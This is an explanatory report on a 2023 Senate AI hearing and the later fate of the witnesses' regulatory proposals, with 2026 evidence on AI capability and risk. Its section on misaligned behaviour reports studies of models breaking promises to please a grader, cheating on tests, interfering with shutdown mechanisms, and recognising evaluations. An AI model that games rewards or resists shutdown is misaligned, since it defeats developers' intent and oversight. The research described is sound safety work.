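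The exact figures are debatable. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation he tried, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

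It is less clear how well models do work that nobody can mark automatically. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from clearly below it a year earlier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on work inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. So models can now carry out long plans, but they do it much better when the task has a clear right answer.

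Russell also doubted that more data and computing power alone would be enough. He thought several conceptual breakthroughs were needed, including a consistent internal model of the world and a way to build up knowledge over time. The years since have not really tested this, because companies combined scale with a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards and penalties. Russell had noted that Google was trying this combination. Reinforcement learning is one of the oldest ideas in AI, used in a draughts program that appeared on television in 1956, so much of the progress came from something less new than the breakthroughs he expected.

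AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that AI was possibly accelerating research at the company by a factor of two, according to Newsroom America. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Evidence of misaligned behaviour

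Some of the best recent evidence concerns the kind of AI Bengio compared to a contractor who knows what the client wants but keeps to the wording. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work. As long as the grader rewards the right things, a model that tries to score well behaves exactly like one that does what its developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart.

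The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to either keep a promise or break it to finish a coding task. The researchers repeated this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

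| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version often acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning and broke the promise anyway. Later versions also sided with the grader more on average across 14 coding tests, though the trend was stronger in some than in others. Højmark and colleagues also studied an open-weight model that had learned to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's wishes by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

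OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, and breaking a promise in a coding exercise is far from escaping human control. But the result supports Bengio's claim that a system can understand its developers' intentions and act against them. Russell had worried about imitation as a source of trouble, whereas this tendency grew during reinforcement learning. In 2023 Bengio asked for strict rules or bans on highly advanced systems at risk of developing their own goals, and he named reinforcement learning as an example, but companies have since greatly expanded its use.

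Evidence on the off switch is more mixed. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that some models, including o3, had interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the behaviour disappeared when the instructions clearly ranked shutdown above the task. The models may have been resolving an ambiguous instruction rather than trying to survive. That would be reassuring about their motives, but an ambiguous instruction is the kind of gap that Bengio described.

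The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio led, concluded that abilities that could undermine human control had improved in tests. Some models can tell a test from real use, and some have learned to disguise plans to cheat. But the report found too little evidence to determine whether or how today's behaviour would lead to a loss of control. It uses that term only for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, a definition that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) also adopts.

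*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reached a similar view by scoring existing studies on whether they measure what they claim to and whether their results would hold outside the test. It rated the plausibility of the scenarios as weak, and attributed this to immature testing methods, not to any finding that the risk is low.

### LeCun's objections

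LeCun shared a prize with Bengio and, according to Bengio, agreed with his timeline, but he has long rejected the conclusion. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people's wish to dominate comes from their evolution as social animals, and that intelligence alone does not produce it. Russell answered in an online exchange that year that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable anyone who might switch it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. He was right that this reasoning requires no wish for power.

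LeCun had a better reply. He said that only very foolish designers would build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objectives, and that they could add more whenever something unforeseen went wrong. Most technologies have become safe in this way. Bengio's testimony gives the counterargument that people may get only a few chances with a superhuman system. They disagree largely about whether the early failures will be small enough to learn from. The failures described above were small enough, since researchers found them in tests. It is less certain that later ones will be, because some models can recognise when they are being tested.

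LeCun has also argued that language models are a dead end, because predicting text does not enable a system to really understand the physical world or to plan. METR's results count against the claim about planning, at least in software. If he is right about the rest, dangerous systems will take longer to arrive and will work differently, but Bengio's argument would still apply to them.

### Bengio's remedy

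Bengio identified four conditions for an AI system to cause major harm: access, alignment, intellectual power and scope of action. He proposed that governments act on each of them. A company widens an AI agent's scope of action, for example, when it gives the agent internet access and a bank account so that it can run an online shop.

Access concerns who can use or modify the agent. Bengio compared this to flying passenger jets, which only a few carefully selected people may do. He proposed licences for the most capable systems. Alignment concerns whether the agent does what the shop's owners intend. Independent auditors would have to test this before the shop used it. The agent's intellectual power depends on its algorithms, computing power and data, so governments could require registration of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. Scope of action concerns what the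 agent can do. A spending limit and a block on opening new accounts would reduce the damage even if every other precaution failed.

The measures can conflict. Restricting access leaves powerful systems in fewer hands, which Hawley feared. To address this, Bengio proposed requiring a substantial share of the licensed organisations to spread the benefits, through public funding or public-interest goals. Commercial pressure also works against limits on scope, because an agent that can do more is worth more to its owner.

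Bengio expected some people to ignore any rules, so he also wanted laboratories to develop defences against rogue AI. The laboratories would be highly secure, ideally non-profit and independent of governments, and spread across several countries under shared oversight. Some of their research would be secret. Spreading them out would let teams try different approaches, and would offer protection if a host country stopped being a democracy while it controlled a superhuman system. He suggested starting with the G7 group of rich democracies or the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

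Bengio wanted the world to spend at least as much on safety as on making AI more capable. Russell doubted that any government agency could match the industry's resources. He told the senators that start-ups pursuing general-purpose AI were receiving about $10 billion a month. His written testimony gave a figure of $20 billion in three months, which is less than $7 billion a month.

The safety rules would have to be global, because a developer could otherwise move to a country without any. Bengio named China as the first country to reach an agreement with. Russell, who had visited China a month earlier, thought Americans slightly overstated the threat from Chinese AI, which he said consisted mostly of inferior copies. Chinese open-weight models are strong in 2026, so that judgment is out of date and an agreement is more important. Bengio's plan ended with a worldwide treaty and a United Nations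 agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. National regulators would enforce minimum standards, and trade barriers would pressure countries that refused. AI would be harder to police than uranium, because anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it.

Bengio told Blumenthal that by his calculations the right regulation could make a rogue AI less likely by "maybe a factor of 100". He did not show those calculations, either at the hearing or in his written testimony. They would need a starting probability and an estimate of how much each measure reduces it, so the number is best read as an expression of his confidence in regulation.

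### International bodies and Bengio's later work

Governments have carried out parts of this plan, mostly those that involve talking and research. In November 2023 Britain held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China signed a declaration on the risks. The summit also started the international safety reports that Bengio leads. In 2024 government AI safety institutes formed a network to compare testing methods, but China was not a founding member. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence, and a regular dialogue between governments on AI policy.

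None of these bodies received the power to inspect a laboratory, license a model or stop a training run. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and largely exempts national security. The clearest step toward rules agreed with China came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers only that use of AI and includes no means of checking compliance.

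In June 2025 Bengio launched his own laboratory, LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI. This system would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It could also estimate whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high. The approach draws on the first step of his 2023 argument, that competence and goals are separable. If they are, it may be possible to build a very competent system with no goals to protect.

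He has become more hopeful as a result, telling *Fortune* in January 2026 that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year. LawZero has yet to show that such a system can keep up with the most capable agents. It is also a single organisation, whereas Bengio had asked the senators for a network of laboratories in several countries, so that the world would still have a defence if one group made a mistake or was captured.

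## The rules the witnesses proposed and what became of them

The laboratories and treaty Bengio proposed needed the agreement of other governments, but Congress could have enacted most of what Amodei and Russell proposed. Amodei emphasized testing models before release most. Russell wanted that too, and he expected the threat of a recall to change how companies spend their money.

### Amodei's three recommendations

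Amodei's first proposal was that the United States secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines and chips to the finished models on companies' servers, to preserve the American lead and keep the technology away from bad actors. A thief who copies a model has in effect exported it, so Amodei wanted the law to hold companies like his own to strict cybersecurity standards.

He also wanted every new and more powerful model to pass a set of safety tests. The tests would run at regular checkpoints during training, so that developers could deal with a dangerous ability early, and again before release. The first tests would check whether a model could help someone carry out a biological, cyber or radiological attack. Later tests could cover bias, privacy or a model's capacity to escape control.

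Last, he asked for money for the science of measurement, because in 2023 it was hard to discover all of a model's bad behaviour without releasing it widely. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, oversee the testing. He also backed the National AI Research Resource, a proposed public pool of computing power for researchers.

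These recommendations depend on one another. He told Blumenthal that if the measurements are poor, the whole regulatory apparatus will be "a rubber stamp". Strict tests may hold American companies back, which the country can accept only while it is well ahead. Controls on the supply chain were meant to protect that lead. Chinese models are now only months behind, which leaves less room for delay than his plan assumed.

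In his written testimony, but not in his opening statement, Amodei conceded that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially, because AI systems are hard to control even when developers put safety first. He wrote that this "may be a necessary outcome", but he hoped companies would instead race to be the first to build a system that could meet the standards.

Hawley was more interested in where the chips come from. Amodei named TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. Hawley suggested limiting or banning Chinese components, but Amodei said he knew little about that and worried more about American products ending up in the wrong places. Hawley then asked what a successful Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production. Amodei said a very large fraction of chips passed through Taiwan at some stage. Russell said an invasion the next day would leave the country in "a huge amount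 of trouble", though he understood there were plans to sabotage TSMC's factories before China could use them. Hawley pointed out that this was the best case. Amodei thought moving production to the United States would take five to seven years, while the biological danger was two or three years away. TSMC's first Arizona factory began volume production in late 2024, but the company still makes its most advanced chips in Taiwan.

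### Russell's rules

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* proposed that AI providers be required to show that their systems meet set safety criteria before selling them, as governments already require for aircraft, medicines, nuclear power and sandwiches. Russell accepted that if no provider could meet the criteria, no systems would be sold. Governments would also license providers and register their systems, their hardware and possibly their large training runs.

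Russell admitted that nobody could write a criterion that would exclude only the systems that threaten human existence. He therefore proposed bright-line rules forbidding systems to copy themselves, break into other computers, help anyone make biological weapons or defame real people. Breaking one of these rules would be enough to have a system withdrawn from the market at once, possibly with a fine for the provider, though obeying them all would not prove it safe.

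He also proposed requiring providers to build in a way to shut down a system and all its copies, show that it works, and use it when they detect something like self-replication. People would have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine.

Finally, one proposed rule would bar algorithms from deciding to kill a human being. In its simplest form, it would forbid computers to control any device designed to cause physical harm, including an armed security camera at someone's front door. Taken literally, that would also ban modern fighter aircraft, which, as Blumenthal remarked in another context, basically fly on computers. A workable version would have to apply to the decision to fire but not to steering.

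Criminals would ignore these rules, so Russell wanted to change computers themselves. Today's computers run almost any program unless they recognise it as malicious, and he wanted them to run only programs they could verify as safe. At first they might only check for a digital signature from an authorised developer, as many browsers do. Later, each program would come with a mathematical proof that it obeys a stated rule, and the hardware would check the proof, which is much easier than finding one. Criminals could not easily make their own chips to avoid these checks, because a factory costs tens of billions of dollars. The proof technique dates from the 1990s and works for exactly defined properties, such as a program staying within its own memory. It cannot be used to prove that a program "will not help a terrorist", because nobody has an equally exact definition of that.

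### How a recall would work

One of Russell's examples was a chatbot that falsely accused an American law professor of sexual harassment. Under his scheme, a regulator would order the company to withdraw the chatbot until it could show that the chatbot would never defame anyone again.

If the company asks its chatbot a million questions about real people and finds no false accusations, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about three in a million. If the public asks ten million such questions a day, the chatbot could still defame up to about 30 people daily. After a billion answers with no false accusations, that limit falls to about one person a month. No amount of testing can prove that the chatbot will never defame anyone, which is one reason Russell prefers mathematical guarantees.

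A company that cannot sell its main product may go out of business. Russell expected this threat to make companies spend some of their own money on safety, either by researching how their systems work or by redesigning the systems until the companies understood them.

Critics object that no language model could comply, because a model produces likely text and a false statement about someone is always possible. Russell anticipated this and told the senators it was "no excuse". But a strict rule would have taken every major chatbot off the market in 2023, and today's models still invent facts. Russell's comparison with nuclear power suggests a more practical standard. He said regulators had first required reactor designs to risk no more than one major core accident in 10,000 years, then one in a million years, and now one in ten million. A recall rule could likewise tolerate some failures,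 with a limit that becomes stricter as engineers learn more, and keep much of the incentive.

Companies might also find easier ways to comply. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would break off its response rather than produce certain names, including Jonathan Turley, the law professor in Russell's example, and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had falsely described as convicted of bribery. Such a filter protects a few people without helping anyone understand how the model works. Lawsuits have not put much pressure on companies either. Russell also cited a radio host's defamation suit against OpenAI, which the host lost in a Georgia court in 2025.

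### Testing, recalls and incident reports

Amodei preferred to catch dangers before release, which is clearly right for biological weapons, because a recall cannot undo a pandemic. But he expected testers to approve a model that turned out to be unsafe at least once, and perhaps repeatedly, so he supported recalls as a backstop. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, complained that consumers often ignore recalls. This matters less when a model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw it from everyone at once, but nobody can recall an open-weight model.

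Blumenthal pointed out that aviation has a system for reporting accidents, whereas an AI company could keep an alarming incident secret. All three witnesses nodded when he asked whether they would favour mandatory reporting, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. Amodei said mandatory reporting did not involve an important trade-off against innovation.

Blumenthal also asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. He said Anthropic had used leading biosecurity experts, while another company had apparently used graduate students. Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise, but thought it more important that the rules could change as people learned which tests worked.

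### A new agency or an existing one

Russell, like Blumenthal, wanted a new agency. He said it would bring expertise into government, give the country one voice in international talks and write rules faster than Congress could. Legislation had already fallen behind the technology in the European Union, which had to add a new section to its AI Act because the drafters had not foreseen language models. Bengio endorsed Russell's recommendations. Amodei called himself "very agnostic" about whether to create an agency or extend the powers of existing ones, as long as it happened fast. NIST, his choice, sets standards but does not punish companies, so Congress would have had to give it new powers or pair it with a regulator.

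Blumenthal worried that industry would capture any agency, so he also wanted individuals to be able to sue. A related objection is that licensing protects incumbents, who can afford the paperwork. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licensing would concentrate the market, so one flaw in a dominant model could affect everyone who relied on it. They also thought enforcement would fail as training became cheaper.

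Russell's testimony partly answers the point about competition, since American restaurants need about ten permits each, yet about 50,000 new ones open every year. But a restaurant permit does not involve months of work with biosecurity experts. A better answer, at least for now, is that licences could apply only to the largest training runs, which small companies cannot afford anyway. The point about enforcement is harder to answer. As training gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover smaller and smaller companies, while a rising one will exempt models as capable as those it once covered.

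### Congress

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for an AI law that closely matched the proposals made at the hearing. It included an independent body to license advanced models, legal liability for harm, export controls and transparency rules. Congress never enacted it.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had introduced another bill in June 2023, on Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The bill would have denied companies that protection in cases involving generative AI. Hawley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in December, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

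The two senators tried again with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models. Developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's bill tracker, *S. 2938*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with extinction risk, analysed the bill favourably in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and LegisLetter lists no action after that.

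In August 2026, the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selection of AI bills by the law firm Steptoe, listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexual images published without consent.

Two later drafts would override state laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House proposal from June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. That blocking power, which was still only in draft, would come closest to what Amodei requested.

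### The White House, NIST and chips

President Biden did more than Congress. His October 2023 executive order made developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety test results to the government. NIST then set up an AI Safety Institute, and in 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to new models before release. The National Science Foundation also opened a pilot of the research computing resource Amodei had supported. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

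In June 2026 Trump signed his own order on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities, and NIST has only a consulting role. The test does not cover biology, Amodei's main concern. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing.

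The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting one agency both set the threshold and judge who meets it, with no outside check. The administration finished the details in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The Biden administration first restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, nine months before the hearing, and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. In January 2025 it extended them to the parameters of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped that rule in May. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Steptoe listed two bills to restrict chip sales that had been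 introduced but not passed.

### State and European laws

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed in September 2025 mainly requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reports and creates a small oversight office. Neither state requires a model to pass a test before release.

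The European Union has adopted more of the witnesses' ideas than any American government. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to notify the European Commission, test for serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine these developers. It can also ask them to withdraw or recall a model, and fine them if they refuse. But developers carry out the tests themselves and do not need a licence to release a model. The Act also requires a way to stop high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A 2026 amendment postponed the first of the high-risk rules until December 2027.

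### Outside evaluators and Anthropic's delay

Some companies now let outsiders examine their work more closely than American law requires. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organisations. Under these agreements, OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Both companies' arrangements are closer to the independent auditing the witnesses wanted than anything that existed in 2023, but they depend on the companies' consent.

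On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In 2023 he had written that mandatory standards might slow the whole industry, but this delay was voluntary and slowed only Anthropic. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

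| Proposal | Proposed by | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Amodei | In force since 2022, with some relaxation for China |
| Mandatory safety tests | Amodei | EU requires developers to test; US federal testing is voluntary |
| Public funding for measurement | Amodei | NIST centre and a research computing pilot |
| Licensing | Russell, Bengio, Blumenthal | Not adopted in the US or EU |
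| Recall | Russell | Available to the European Commission; no US equivalent |
| Termination obligation | Russell | Vetoed in California; EU rule for high-risk systems postponed |
| Right to know one is talking to a machine | Russell | EU law since August 2026; narrower laws in some US states |
| Ban on algorithms that decide to kill | Russell | No general ban |
| Hardware that runs only provably safe software | Russell | No government requires it |
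| New US agency | Russell, Blumenthal | Not created |
| Incident reporting | Blumenthal, with all three witnesses agreeing | Law in the EU and California; New York from January 2027 |
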